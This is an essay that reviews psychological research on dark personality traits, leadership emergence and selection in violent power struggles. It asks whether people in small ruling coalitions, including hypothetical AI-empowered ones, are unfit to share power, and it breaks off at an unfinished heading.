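# Personality traits of people who seize and hold power in very small coalitions

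## What does it mean to say that some people are unfit to share power?

A small ruling coalition is a group of about two to twenty people who jointly hold supreme power over a country and could remove one another. Military juntas and party politburos are familiar examples. Some of these groups last for decades and others end in arrests. The usual explanations are based on the members' circumstances, such as who commands which troops, how much each member can see of what the others are doing, and what happens to the loser of a failed coup. Another explanation is that the people who get into such groups may be, by temperament, bad at sharing power with anyone, so that a bargain ten ordinary people could keep for a lifetime would fail among them.

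Rulers have always needed many other people, and advanced AI could remove much of that need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) traces this dependence through taxes, armies and law. Citizens earn the income that the state taxes. They also staff the police and the army, so a government that mistreats the people it recruits soldiers from risks a coup, or soldiers who stand aside while someone else overthrows it. In oil states, where rulers need little tax, they can buy the loyalty of elites and officers, and citizens take less part in politics. AI systems that did the productive work, surveillance and policing could loosen all these ties at once. An interview with the researcher Rose Hadshar on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, opens with a scenario in which elections continue and voters choose whoever offers the most material comfort, while a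 handful of people settle foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

An AI-empowered ruling group is a small ruling coalition whose AI systems do the work and enforcement that once required many people's support. Its members would have little to fear from popular protest or military mutiny, so peace among them would depend on how they treated one another. "Unfit to share power" is a comparative term. People high in certain traits are less fit to share power if a group full of them would break its agreements with one another more often than a group drawn from the general population, given the same position, weapons, information and prospects. Cruelty towards the population is a separate matter, since someone can terrorize his subjects and still be a dependable partner to his colleagues.

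### The traits

Dominance motivation is the wish to hold rank through authority, control and intimidation, while prestige motivation is the wish to hold it through freely given respect and admiration. *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* (Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues, 2019) presents questionnaires for both and adds a leadership motive, the wish to take responsibility for a group and steer it to a common goal. It uses Stalin, Stephen Hawking and Angela Merkel as examples of dominance, prestige and leadership respectively. All three motives relate strongly to a general desire for power. The dominance motive was associated with anger and verbal aggression, and only it predicted retaliation in dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another. Only the leadership motive predicted who had reached a higher rank across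 various professions.

The dark triad is a set of three correlated traits that psychologists study at the milder levels found in the general population. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* characterizes narcissism by arrogance, superiority and entitlement, Machiavellianism by cynicism and cold manipulation, and psychopathy by callousness, recklessness and lack of remorse. Many researchers now add sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, to make a dark tetrad, as *The Dark Tetrad* does.

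Each trait in the triad has an outgoing side and an antagonistic side. A narcissist may mainly seek admiration or mainly put rivals down, and a psychopathic person may be mainly bold or mainly mean. This difference matters for sharing power because boldness could help someone become a leader without making them a bad partner, while meanness looks like a direct threat to any partnership. A single total score mixes the two.

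The three traits correlate with one another at 0.25 to 0.50, according to *Beyond the Pale*, a study of attitudes to COVID-19 rules. Moshagen and colleagues take this overlap as a sign of a general dark factor, "D", much as overlapping scores on mental tests suggest a general factor of intelligence. D is the tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly, at other people's expense, while holding beliefs that justify doing so.

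Other researchers think that older personality models already cover the common core, as *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* explains. Some identify it with low Honesty-Humility. Honesty-Humility, one of six traits in the HEXACO model, is the disposition to be sincere, fair and unwilling to exploit others, even when one could. Others identify the core with disagreeableness, the tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, selfish and manipulative, which is the low end of agreeableness in the better-known five-factor model. The words "even when one could" are the important ones for rulers, because most people seldom get the chance to exploit others without consequence, while a member of an AI-empowered ruling group would have it every day, at least with regard to outsiders.

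Risk acceptance is willingness to take a gamble that a cautious person would refuse at the same odds. It differs from optimism, because even a cautious person may join a plot that he mistakenly thinks will probably succeed. Someone who joins knowing that it will probably fail accepts risk.

### Traits, motives and conduct

A trait is a lasting tendency, a motive is something a person wants, and conduct is what the person does on a given occasion. The literature on rank blurs them. Körner, Overbeck and Schütz (2025), in *Structuring hierarchy concepts*, found 67 validated scales for power, status, dominance, prestige and the related motives, and complain that researchers use the same scale for different concepts and different scales for the same one. Suessenbach and colleagues treat dominance as a motive, *Dominance and Prestige* treats it as a strategy of using coercion and intimidation to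 gain rank, and *Whither dominance?*, an evolutionary review, treats it as a trait. According to that review, many scales labelled "dominance", "leadership" and "assertiveness" measure the same thing. A study of "dominant" people may therefore be about people who want to frighten others, or merely about people who speak up in meetings.

People who want power don't always get it. Stavrova (2023), in *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it*, reports that cynical people score higher on the dominance motive and want power more to avoid being exploited than to exploit others. Among about 9,000 employees followed for up to ten years, the more cynical were less likely to reach a leadership position.

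Conduct is the hardest of the three to interpret, because a situation can force it. A junta member who has a colleague arrested may enjoy destroying rivals, or he may be a mild man who learned that the colleague was planning to arrest him. If historians infer ruthlessness from the arrest and then explain the arrest by the ruthlessness, their reasoning is circular. Evidence for the personality account has to come from outside the quarrels it is meant to explain, such as conduct before the person came to power, or behaviour in experiments where everyone faces the same choices.

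### How psychologists measure the traits

Measures of dark traits rely mostly on what people report about themselves. In the 16-item version of the D questionnaire, respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dark traits and long-term risk, reports answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Nearly 17 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. More than a fifth said they would take a punch if it meant that someone they disliked would take two. Ten people picked at random would usually include one or two who endorse the first of those statements, so a ruling group can contain someone with this tendency even without selecting for it. High scores across the whole questionnaire are much rarer. Among visitors to the researchers' website, an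 average answer of 4 puts a person at about the 97th percentile.

Labels such as "psychopath" depend on where the researcher sets the cutoff on a continuum. In a meta-analysis of 16 samples that the essay cites, the estimated prevalence of psychopathy among adults was 4.5 per cent across all instruments, and 1.2 per cent on the checklist that gives most weight to criminal behaviour.

People can lie in self-reports, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to. Ratings by colleagues and acquaintances avoid some of this problem, although a charming manipulator may have fooled them too. For heads of state, researchers usually rely on experts who rate the leaders from a distance and already know how their rule turned out, which may bias the ratings.

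### What a correlation of 0.1 or 0.3 means

A correlation coefficient, written *r*, measures how closely a trait and an outcome follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0, a straight line doesn't help predict the outcome from a person's score on the trait, and at 1 it predicts the outcome exactly. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation in the outcome that goes along with variation in the trait, so an *r* of 0.1 corresponds to 1 per cent and an *r* of 0.3 to 9 per cent.

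More concretely, if we pick two people at random and guess that the one with more of the trait will also score higher on the outcome, we will be right half the time when there is no correlation, about 53% of the time when *r* = 0.1, and about 60% when *r* = 0.3. Neither correlation is much use for judging an individual. (These percentages come from the formula ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, which applies to scores that follow the bell curve.)

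Even a weak correlation between a dark trait and success at getting power can matter at the very top. Suppose the ten people who rule a country of ten million are the ten most successful of all its inhabitants at getting power. On a bell curve, the top one in a million average about five standard deviations above the mean. If the trait correlates at 0.1 with success at getting power, the ten will average half a standard deviation above the mean on that trait, higher than about 69 per cent of the population. If it correlates at 0.3, they will average one and a half, higher than about 93 per cent. This arithmetic assumes that a correlation measured among ordinary people also holds at the top, which is a large assumption, since lying, for example, may help a junior manager but ruin a minister.

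A correlation also doesn't show which way the influence runs. If powerful people score higher on callousness, they may have been callous before they gained power, or power may have made them callous.

### The case that malevolent people rise and bargain badly

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, connected this psychology with advanced technology. They define malevolent people as those with at least some highly elevated dark tetrad traits, and argue that such people often reach power. As evidence they cite Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot, among others, and the craving for power and fame that comes with narcissism and Machiavellianism. They add that where politics is unstable and law is absent, anyone reluctant to murder or betray is at a considerable disadvantage. This would create a selection effect, in which rulers differ from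 the general population because of how they gained power. They note that hereditary monarchy and appointment by lottery have no such effect, so rulers chosen in those ways are as likely to be malevolent as anyone else.

They next claim that malevolent people are less opposed than the average person to making threats, and "plausibly less motivated to pursue peaceful bargaining strategies", so conflicts involving them escalate more often. They cite two kinds of study for the part about threats. One found that antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common among criminal offenders, 45 per cent of whom had convictions for robbery or extortion, as in a comparison group. The other found that all three dark triad traits correlate with "hard tactics" at work, including threats of punishment. Neither group closely resembles a ruling council. They cite no study for the part about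 peaceful bargaining.

They acknowledge much of this. They call the evidence that ties malevolent leaders to broad dangers such as war, extremism and reckless decisions "fairly weak", say they are only somewhat confident in those connections, and treat the scenarios with advanced AI as speculative. They also concede that ideology has probably shaped history more than personality has, and that observers may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. They answer the view that personality hardly matters by noting that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but caused far less harm. That is a fair point, though the three men ruled under very different conditions.

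They are mainly concerned with what a malevolent ruler would do to everybody else. They mention in passing that the inner circle of an autocratic state might gain control of the Earth, but do not ask whether the circle would stay united.

### The steps of the claim

Applied to a small ruling coalition, the claim of unfitness breaks into six steps.

1. Ruthless people rise. Those who reach high positions score higher on the dark traits, or lower on Honesty-Humility, than the population they came from.
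2. Violent struggles select them further. Where losers go to prison or die, the survivors are more ruthless, or more accepting of risk, than people who win elections or promotions.
3. Their traits damage agreements. Offered the same deal, they break it more often than other people do.
4. The damage persists among equals. A bully may turn careful once everyone at the table can hit back, or several bullies together may be worse than one.
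5. It matters beside incentives. If anyone at all would strike first in a given position, or nobody would, the members' characters make little difference there.
6. An AI route to power does not undo the selection. People may get into such a group through companies, laboratories or government offices, with no civil war to survive. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* rests partly on the view that people willing to take over are likelier to have dark triad traits.

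Either ordinary careers or violent struggles would be enough to bring ruthless people into the coalition. The other four steps must all hold. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent.

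## Are people who rise to power more ruthless than others?

People who argue that the ruthless are unfit to share power assume that ruthless people tend to rise. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary workplaces, where researchers can test thousands of people directly. The people who rise there differ little from those who don't, and on some traits not at all. The difference looks much larger among heads of government, but researchers can rarely test them and have to ask people who have watched them from a distance.

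### Students who became managers

To find out whether nastiness helps people become bosses, researchers have to measure it before anyone has become one. In *People with disagreeable personalities ... do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) used personality questionnaires that undergraduates and business students at three American universities had filled in between 1999 and 2008. In 2018, on average 14 years later, they asked these former students how much power they now had at work. They preregistered both of their studies, fixing the analysis plan in advance, which left them little room to hunt for a pattern afterwards.

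The first study measured the power of 457 people by combining their influence over important decisions, their ability to reward and punish subordinates, and their rank in the hierarchy. Disagreeableness barely predicted power. Its standardized coefficient, the number of standard deviations by which power rises for each standard deviation of the trait, was 0.045. The coefficient for extraversion, the tendency to be sociable, energetic and assertive, was 0.252. In the second study, of 214 different people, 540 coworkers also rated the participants' power and behaviour. The coefficients were 0.020 for disagreeableness and 0.24 for extraversion.

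The researchers then looked for conditions in which disagreeableness might still help people gain power. They found no sign that moderately disagreeable people did best, as might happen if such people avoided being either pushovers or outcasts. Disagreeableness was no more useful to men than to women, or in large organisations than in small ones. The test closest to high politics concerned workplaces that participants described as harsh, suspicious and selfish. Disagreeable people may have had a slight extra advantage there in the first study (a coefficient of 0.069), but chance could easily produce a figure of that size, and in the second study the coefficient was only 0.03.

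Anderson and colleagues explain why disagreeable people had no advantage in gaining power by two effects that cancel out. Disagreeable people intimidated their colleagues more, which was associated with more power, but they also helped and cared for their colleagues less, which was associated with less power. In standardized units, the intimidation added about 0.114 to a disagreeable person's power and the lack of generosity subtracted about 0.156. Extraverts did more of everything associated with power, including slightly more intimidation. A weakness of this analysis is that the same people rated behaviour and power at the same time, so a colleague's promotion may have affected how they remembered that colleague's behaviour. The participants also chose which coworkers to nominate as raters.

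The researchers' claim that "nasty individuals reach the top just as often as nice individuals" goes further than their data. Their participants were about 38 years old on average and had studied at American universities that the researchers describe as elite. Few people have reached the top by that age. Pooling the two studies gives a coefficient of about 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.11. The true value could therefore be 0.1, and even a link that weak could matter among the very few who get furthest.

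How far the losses from being ungenerous cancel the gains from aggression also depends on the setting. In an office, an ungenerous person is at a disadvantage because colleagues can withhold their help. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether disagreeableness might be an advantage where social relationships matter little. Someone who could force others to help would keep the gains from aggression and lose less by being ungenerous.

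### Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism at work

Narcissism, a narrower trait than general nastiness, might help people rise to power where nastiness doesn't. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis that separates leadership emergence from effectiveness. Emergence is whether other people see someone as a leader, and effectiveness is how well that person leads. Across 18 samples totaling 3,131 people, narcissism correlated at 0.16 with emergence (0.12 before correcting for imprecise questionnaires). Across 32 samples totaling 5,593 people, it correlated at 0.03 with effectiveness, which is indistinguishable from zero.

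Twelve of the 18 emergence samples consisted of undergraduates, many of them in group discussions without an appointed leader, so the 0.16 correlation mostly describes who takes charge in a group of strangers. The correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known the person longer, although with so few samples the difference may be due to chance. Grijalva and colleagues cite an experiment by Paulhus in which groups met over several weeks. Members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but by the end they used words such as "hostile, arrogant, and cold".

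Narcissists tend to be extraverted, and once Grijalva and colleagues held extraversion constant, the link between narcissism and emergence as a leader disappeared (the coefficient fell to −0.03). That result helps to explain why narcissists rise, but a process that favours extraverts will still bring in more than the usual share of narcissists, even if nobody wanted them. The selection can't be very strong, though, because narcissism scores varied almost as widely among the leaders in these studies as in the questionnaire's reference data (a ratio of 0.97).

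The main source on psychopathy is *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), a meta-analysis of 92 studies by Landay, Harms and Credé. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Landay and Harms report that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become business leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. According to the abstract, reprinted by Medical Brief, psychopathic tendencies in men had weak positive correlations with both becoming a leader and being an effective one. In women, they correlated with lower effectiveness and had almost no correlation with becoming a leader. The weak correlations in men are the better guide to past ruling groups, which were overwhelmingly male.

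*In the Service of the Prince*, a meta-analysis of 163 samples and 510,925 people by Marbut, Harms and Credé (2025), found no consistent link between Machiavellianism and becoming a leader, looking like one, or performing well as one. Marbut told Dolan (2025), for *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders*, that Machiavellians are "no less likely than anyone else" to be in leadership roles. This is surprising because, as *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad* recounts, Christie and Geis based their 1970 questionnaire for the trait on the principles of Machiavelli's *The Prince*, a handbook for people who want to seize and keep political power. Cynical employees were less likely to rise in Stavrova's data, but cynicism is only part of Machiavellianism, and the cunning part may make up for it.

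Political skill seems to affect how well Machiavellians lead. *Machiavellian Leader Effectiveness* (2022) studied 153 leaders, together with their superiors and subordinates. Leaders who combined strong Machiavellianism with strong political skill succeeded at transformational leadership, a style in which the leader inspires followers and helps them develop. Less politically skilled Machiavellians presumably drop out on the way to high office, so those who remain may be more capable than the average Machiavellian, though a sample of 153 managers can't establish that.

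Dark traits are a far better guide to how a leader treats the people below him. Marbut and colleagues found that Machiavellianism accounted for nearly half the variation in how good followers thought their relationship with the leader was (a correlation of about −0.7) and more than a quarter of the variation in abusive supervision (about 0.5). *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025), a pair of meta-analyses from Virginia Tech, found a correlation of 0.44 between leaders' narcissism and destructive leadership across 24 samples. Some of this must be an artefact of having the same employee rate both the boss's personality and his behaviour, because an employee who hates his boss is likely to call him both manipulative and abusive. Even so, bullying bosses are more memorable than the many pleasant ones, so people may overestimate how much bullying helped them rise.

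In *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, Roth and Klehe (2025) found that psychopathy affects people's behavior at work more than researchers used to think. Across 166 samples and 49,350 people, it substantially lowered performance and voluntary helpfulness, and raised misconduct such as bullying and sabotage. Most of the damage comes from secondary psychopathy, the impulsive, hostile and easily stressed kind, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*. Primary psychopathy, the cold, fearless and domineering kind, did less harm. If employers promote people partly on performance, they will tend to hold back people with secondary psychopathy and promote more of those with primary psychopathy. This is an inference, because Roth and Klehe didn't measure promotions.

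### Psychopaths among chief executives

Landay and Harms call the link they found between psychopathy and leadership modest and "nowhere near the level suggested by the media". In a 2018 Iowa State University news release, Credé says there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths staff every executive suite. Anyone who quotes a percentage of psychopathic chief executives also needs to name the test and cutoff used.

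A rough calculation helps show which percentages are believable. If only 1.2 per cent of adults meet the cutoff for psychopathy, chief executives are the most successful one in a thousand adults, and psychopathy correlates with success at 0.1, then about 2.7 per cent of chief executives would meet the cutoff. That is more than double the share among all adults but still a small minority. For one in ten chief executives to meet it, the correlation would have to be about 0.3. Landay and colleagues found only a weak correlation, which conventionally means around 0.1.

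### Candidates and strongmen

A manager needs a superior to promote him, whereas a politician has to win votes and defeat open rivals, and a dictator has to survive his rivals. Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, compared the personalities of 157 candidates in 81 elections around the world between June 2016 and July 2019. After each election they sent a questionnaire to scholars of that country's politics. More than 1,800 replied, an average of 6.3 for each candidate. The scholars rated candidates on the Big Five traits and the dark triad by scoring two statements for each trait, such as that the candidate "tends to be callous or insensitive", from 0 to 4.

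Nai and Toros then classed 14 of the candidates as autocrats because political and media observers commonly describe them that way. The 14 include Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte, Narendra Modi, Benjamin Netanyahu and Donald Trump. All 14 had stood in competitive elections and held high office. Nai and Toros left out well-known figures, such as Marine Le Pen, who had not gained national power. They compared the 14 with the other 143 candidates, and separately with the 59 right-wing candidates among them. The average ratings were as follows.

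| Trait (0 to 4) | Autocrats | All other candidates | Other right-wing candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |
| Emotional stability | 1.60 | 2.26 | 2.05 |

The autocrats also scored lower on agreeableness, at 1.17 against 1.79 for all other candidates. They didn't differ reliably on conscientiousness or openness. Nai and Toros put the gaps in agreeableness and the dark traits at 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations, but their formula assumes two groups of equal size. The groups had 14 and 143 people, so their test statistics imply gaps of about 0.9 to 1.2 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen autocrat would be rated higher on psychopathy than a randomly chosen other candidate about 80 per cent of the time. Against other right-wing candidates, it would be about 70 per cent.

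These differences are much bigger than any found between managers and their staff, but they are differences between one kind of politician and another. The scholars did not rate a random sample of citizens on the same scale, so the ratings can't show whether politicians in general have darker personalities than the people who vote for them. The candidates as a whole scored highest on narcissism. Emmanuel Macron, whom Nai and Toros did not class as an autocrat, was among those who scored above 3.5.

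*A scoping review ... of dark personality traits in political figures* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) covers other work on the same surveys that bears on whether voters reward these traits. In one analysis, each extra point of rated psychopathy went with a vote share about 6 per cent higher. Narcissism helped some right-wing candidates, and Machiavellianism made no significant difference. However, the scholars who rated the candidates received their questionnaires in the week after the election, when they already knew who had won, so they may have seen a winner's aggression as cold calculation and a loser's as bad temper.

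### What people who rate leaders already know

Scholars who rate a president as callous have usually never met him, and know him only through his speeches, his policies and what journalists have written. If he has locked up reporters, they will reasonably call him callous, but the rating then partly restates what he did. This is a serious problem for using the ratings to explain why autocrats behave as they do. Nai and Toros point out that they classified the autocrats independently of the ratings, and never asked the scholars whether a candidate was an autocrat. That prevents the most obvious circularity, but the scholars had been watching the same conduct as the journalists whose descriptions guided the classification.

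Raters' dislike of a politician may also bias their scores. The scholars placed themselves slightly left of centre on average, at 4.39 on a ten-point scale, and all 14 autocrats were on the right. Dislike of the right may account for some of the gaps, which shrink when the autocrats are compared with other right-wing candidates. But the gaps could also shrink because right-wing politicians really do score higher. Among ordinary voters, the bias can be strong. In surveys of Americans that Smith and colleagues summarize, strong Democrats gave Donald Trump an average of 6.50 for Machiavellianism and strong Republicans gave him 3.80, although both groups had largely seen the same public conduct.

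When Nai and Toros analysed all eight traits together, a single dimension accounted for 52.6 per cent of the variation among candidates. It ran from candidates who seemed friendly, conscientious and calm to those who seemed narcissistic, psychopathic and manipulative. Nai and Toros note that people tend to judge public figures using simplified schemes of this sort. The scholars' answers to the separate questions may therefore have largely reflected a general verdict on each candidate.

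Nai and Toros offer two reasons to trust the ratings. Students who rated some of the same politicians largely agreed with the scholars, and the ratings often matched newspaper descriptions. This shows that the ratings reliably measure a politician's reputation, but the reputation may not be accurate, because the students and scholars could both have got it from the newspapers.

The ratings have some value because outsiders often notice things that people won't admit about themselves, and public conduct over many years is evidence about character. Ratings also let researchers study people who would never take a personality test. They are most useful for comparing leaders whom the raters know equally well and dislike equally. They are least useful for deciding whether a hated leader's character caused the things people hate him for.

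### Presidents and dictators

Smith and colleagues found 40 studies of dark traits in real politicians, published in English since 2002. Researchers relied wholly or partly on outside observers in 80 per cent of them. Half of the studies covered only the United States, and nearly half reported findings about Donald Trump. The literature therefore contains little about people who take power without an election.

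Rubenzer and Faschingbauer asked biographers and other experts to complete personality questionnaires about American presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush. Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) used the answers to estimate psychopathic traits in 42 presidents. Presidents who scored high on boldness (fearless dominance) also rated better for overall performance, persuasiveness and handling of crises. Those who scored high on impulsive antisociality had almost no advantages, and Congress was more likely to consider impeaching them. This resembles the workplace findings that boldness helps people while hostility hurts them. But all 42 men had become president, so comparing them can't show what got them into office.

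Coolidge, Segal and a colleague asked academics and people who had lived under Adolf Hitler, Saddam Hussein or Kim Jong-il to fill in a personality disorder questionnaire about that ruler. The average sadism scores were 75.9 for Hitler, 81.0 for Hussein and 81.1 for Kim, and all three men scored between 74 and 77 on narcissism. The general population averages 50 on this questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 10, so the raters placed all three more than two standard deviations above average on both traits, and Hussein and Kim about three above average on sadism.

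These results can't be generalized to all dictators. The researchers chose three of the most notorious rulers of the past century, and everyone who filled in a questionnaire about Hitler knew what he had done. Some of the people who had lived under Saddam Hussein may have suffered badly because of him, which would make them well informed but far from impartial. The studies would also need to include less notorious dictators, such as those who inherited a party and ran it quietly for twenty years.

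Haviland and colleagues (2004) measured how closely the profiles of 42 past and present national leaders matched an expert sketch of a typical psychopath, on a scale where 0 means no resemblance. The 29 leaders they classed as respected averaged −0.14, and the 13 they classed as controversial averaged 0.21, which is only a mild resemblance. The comparison is flawed, however, because a leader's cruelty can both make him controversial and make his profile look psychopathic.

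### Faking a questionnaire

Asking politicians directly would remove the problem of reputation. Smith and colleagues found that researchers had done so, at least in part, in 17.5 per cent of the studies. Maier and colleagues built a six-item questionnaire for politicians and gave it to 1,632 candidates in German state elections. The candidates reported moderate levels of dark traits, and levels were higher among those who were younger, more right-wing or more extreme. Nai and Toros cite a study by Schumacher and Zettler (2019) in which Danish politicians scored higher than Danish voters on Honesty-Humility.

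A questionnaire alone can't show whether Danish politicians are more honest than their voters or just better at sounding honest, because most questions about dark traits are easy to see through. One common narcissism test asks people to choose between liking to be the centre of attention and preferring to blend in with the crowd. Anyone who has a reason to look modest and sees what the question is for can pick the modest answer. A cleverer person can also pick the unflattering answer now and then, so that the result looks natural. Manipulative people have fewer scruples about doing this, so tests for manipulativeness work worst on the people they are meant to identify.

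Test publishers know that people may answer in ways they think will make a good impression. The narcissism scale that companies use for hiring, which supplied much of the data in Grijalva and colleagues' meta-analysis, consists of 14 less obvious statements mixed into a longer questionnaire. One of them is "If I were in charge I could get this country moving again". A narcissist may agree with it and think he has made a good impression. People's accounts of themselves can also differ widely from other people's accounts of them. In the same meta-analysis, narcissism correlated at 0.29 with leaders' ratings of their own leadership, but at 0.04 with their supervisors' ratings and 0.02 with their peers' ratings.

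People fake more when they have more to lose. A candidate or an official applying for a sensitive post has a lot to lose, but the students in Anderson and colleagues' research had nothing to gain by lying, since they got course credit whatever they answered. Their answers also fit later descriptions of them. Fourteen years on, those who had described themselves as disagreeable tended to be described, by themselves and their coworkers, as more intimidating (a correlation of 0.22) and less caring (−0.23). Marbut adds that Machiavellians openly admit to their tactics in research of this kind. Faking is therefore a poor explanation for the weak results in ordinary workplaces, though it is a much more plausible problem in what a powerful politician writes about himself.

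### How large the difference is

In ordinary careers, the correlation between dark traits and getting ahead is probably between 0 and 0.15. Disagreeableness and Machiavellianism are near the bottom of that range, psychopathy among men is a little higher, and narcissism is near the top. Several large meta-analyses and two careful long-term studies support this range, so a correlation as high as 0.3 across ordinary organisations would be surprising. The evidence is much less consistent on whether the true figure is 0.02 or 0.1, which could be the more important question for the few people at the very top.

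The ratings suggest that elected strongmen differ from other candidates by around one standard deviation, and from other right-wing politicians by 0.6 to 0.75 on the dark traits. Nobody knows how much of this gap reflects reputation. If half of the gap with other right-wing politicians did, the remaining 0.3 to 0.4 would still be larger than a correlation of 0.05 could produce at any ordinary level of selection. It is reasonable to believe that elected strongmen are more ruthless than their rivals, but no particular estimate of the difference deserves much trust.

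The evidence is weakest for people who take power by force. It consists of a few studies of infamous men, rated by people who already knew what those men had done. Better evidence would have to come from records made before the ruler took power, such as school reports, army assessments and letters from people who knew him, compared with the same records for his classmates. Until someone makes this comparison for coup leaders, the belief that they are unusually ruthless rests mainly on what they did to win, and a gentler man in the same struggle might have had to do much of it too. Smith and colleagues call for studies that follow politicians over time, for similar reasons.

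## What kind of person does a violent struggle for power select?

In ordinary careers, ruthless people gain little from their ruthlessness, partly because colleagues stop helping them. A coup or civil war might reward them more, since a contender can imprison or kill people who would otherwise hold his conduct against him. Nobody has given personality tests to the contenders in such a struggle and then compared the winners with the losers. The relevant work consists of an old argument about dictatorships, some mathematical models of how rulers recruit and choose their colleagues, and tests of convicted Mafia members, who also rely on violence and can't enforce agreements in court.

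A struggle for power selects people in three stages. It determines who takes part, which contenders reach the top, and which winners remain in power after the purges that follow. Each stage may favour different people. Someone might need boldness to join a plot, trusted friends to win, and the ability to seem harmless to outlast a purge.

Historians mostly see the people who passed all three, because rulers who stepped down quietly when they lost support appear less in the historical record than those who fought to stay.

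### Why decent people might stay away

"Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of the economist Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), is the best-known argument that dictatorships select bad people. Hayek was answering people who thought that the Nazi regime was cruel because thugs happened to found it, and that decent people could run a similar system well.

Hayek also argues that a dictator needs a large group of supporters with similar views, and he gives three reasons to expect the worst elements of society to form it. Educated people disagree more, so a large group with similar views will have cruder tastes. The leader then adds gullible people who will accept any creed they hear often enough. He unites these supporters through hatred of an enemy, because people agree on that more easily than on any positive task. Hayek offers no evidence for his low opinion of the less educated, and this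 part of his argument would have little bearing on a group that took power without a mass movement.

Hayek's account of officials bears more directly on rulers. He argues that a dictator who wants to impose one plan on a whole society must soon either break ordinary moral rules or fail, so he needs helpers who will spy, deceive and shoot hostages. This creates an entry filter, because decent people have little reason to want jobs that carry great risk, take away their independence and give them no chance to pursue their own ideals. The jobs mainly satisfy a taste for power and for being obeyed. There is also a winning filter, because unscrupulous people find plenty of openings when "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". Hayek's examples are the Gestapo and the administration of concentration camps, which in his view led to the highest posts and had no room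 for humane feelings.

Hayek supports his argument with examples but does not compare the people who rose with those who tried and failed. He was also writing about states that plan the entire economy, so his argument applies less clearly to a junta that does not. He concedes that a transition without violence might produce "a better type of leader", which suggests he thought selection depended partly on violence, but he doesn't say how much.

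Hayek's argument has a more serious gap on the question of sharing power. He writes that the dictator's helpers must have no convictions of their own and must be "unreservedly committed to the person of the leader". Such people are dangerous to the population but obedient colleagues. The argument explains why a dictator's police chief would be cruel, but gives no reason to expect him to turn on the dictator.

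### How much a weak filter can do

The arithmetic for the ten rulers of a country of ten million also applies to a contest for power. Suppose that one contender in 1,000 wins, and that success correlates with ruthlessness at *r*. The winners average about 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in success, so they average about 0.34 standard deviations above the mean in ruthlessness if *r* = 0.1, and about 1.0 if *r* = 0.3.

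The effect on extreme cases is larger. About 2.3 per cent of people are more than two standard deviations above the mean on any trait that follows a bell curve. Among the winners, the share rises to about 5 per cent if *r* = 0.1 and 15 per cent if *r* = 0.3. If *q* is this share and the members of a group of five are drawn independently, the chance that at least one of them is this extreme is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵.

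| | No selection | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners' average ruthlessness (standard deviations above the mean) | 0 | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| Share of winners above two standard deviations | 2.3% | 5% | 15% |
| Chance of at least one in a group of five | 11% | 22% | 56% |
| Chance of at least one in a group of ten | 21% | 38% | 80% |

Nobody knows which column fits a violent struggle. The middle column shows roughly what to expect if coups reward ruthlessness about as strongly as companies do. The right-hand column applies only if violence rewards it much more strongly, which is plausible, but no one has measured it. "Ruthlessness" here doesn't include the willingness to gamble, which violent contests may select for separately.

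Filters can add up or cancel out. The table's figures are based on contenders who start out no more ruthless than anyone else. If only one person in 100 enters the struggle, and entering also correlates with ruthlessness at 0.1, the winners will average about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean instead of 0.34, and the table's chance for a group of five rises from 22 to about 34 per cent. But if a victorious leader then keeps only the one colleague in ten whom he trusts most, and his trust correlates with ruthlessness at −0.2, the survivors will average about 0.35 standard deviations lower than the winners, which is enough to cancel the effect of the winning filter at *r* = 0.1.

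The assumption of independent draws is doubtful, because members of ruling groups choose one another. If ruthless people joined only with each other, then at *r* = 0.3 ruthless people would appear in 15 per cent of groups rather than 56 per cent, but they would make up the whole of those groups. If a ruthless founder preferred meek colleagues, many groups would contain exactly one ruthless person.

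The line at two standard deviations is also arbitrary. The most ruthless of five people picked at random from the public will, on average, be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, higher than 88 per cent of the population. Selection at *r* = 0.1 raises this to about 1.5, and selection at 0.3 to about 2.1. So even a group of five ordinary people would typically include someone fairly ruthless, and weak selection makes that person only somewhat more ruthless.

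### Why one ruthless member may be enough

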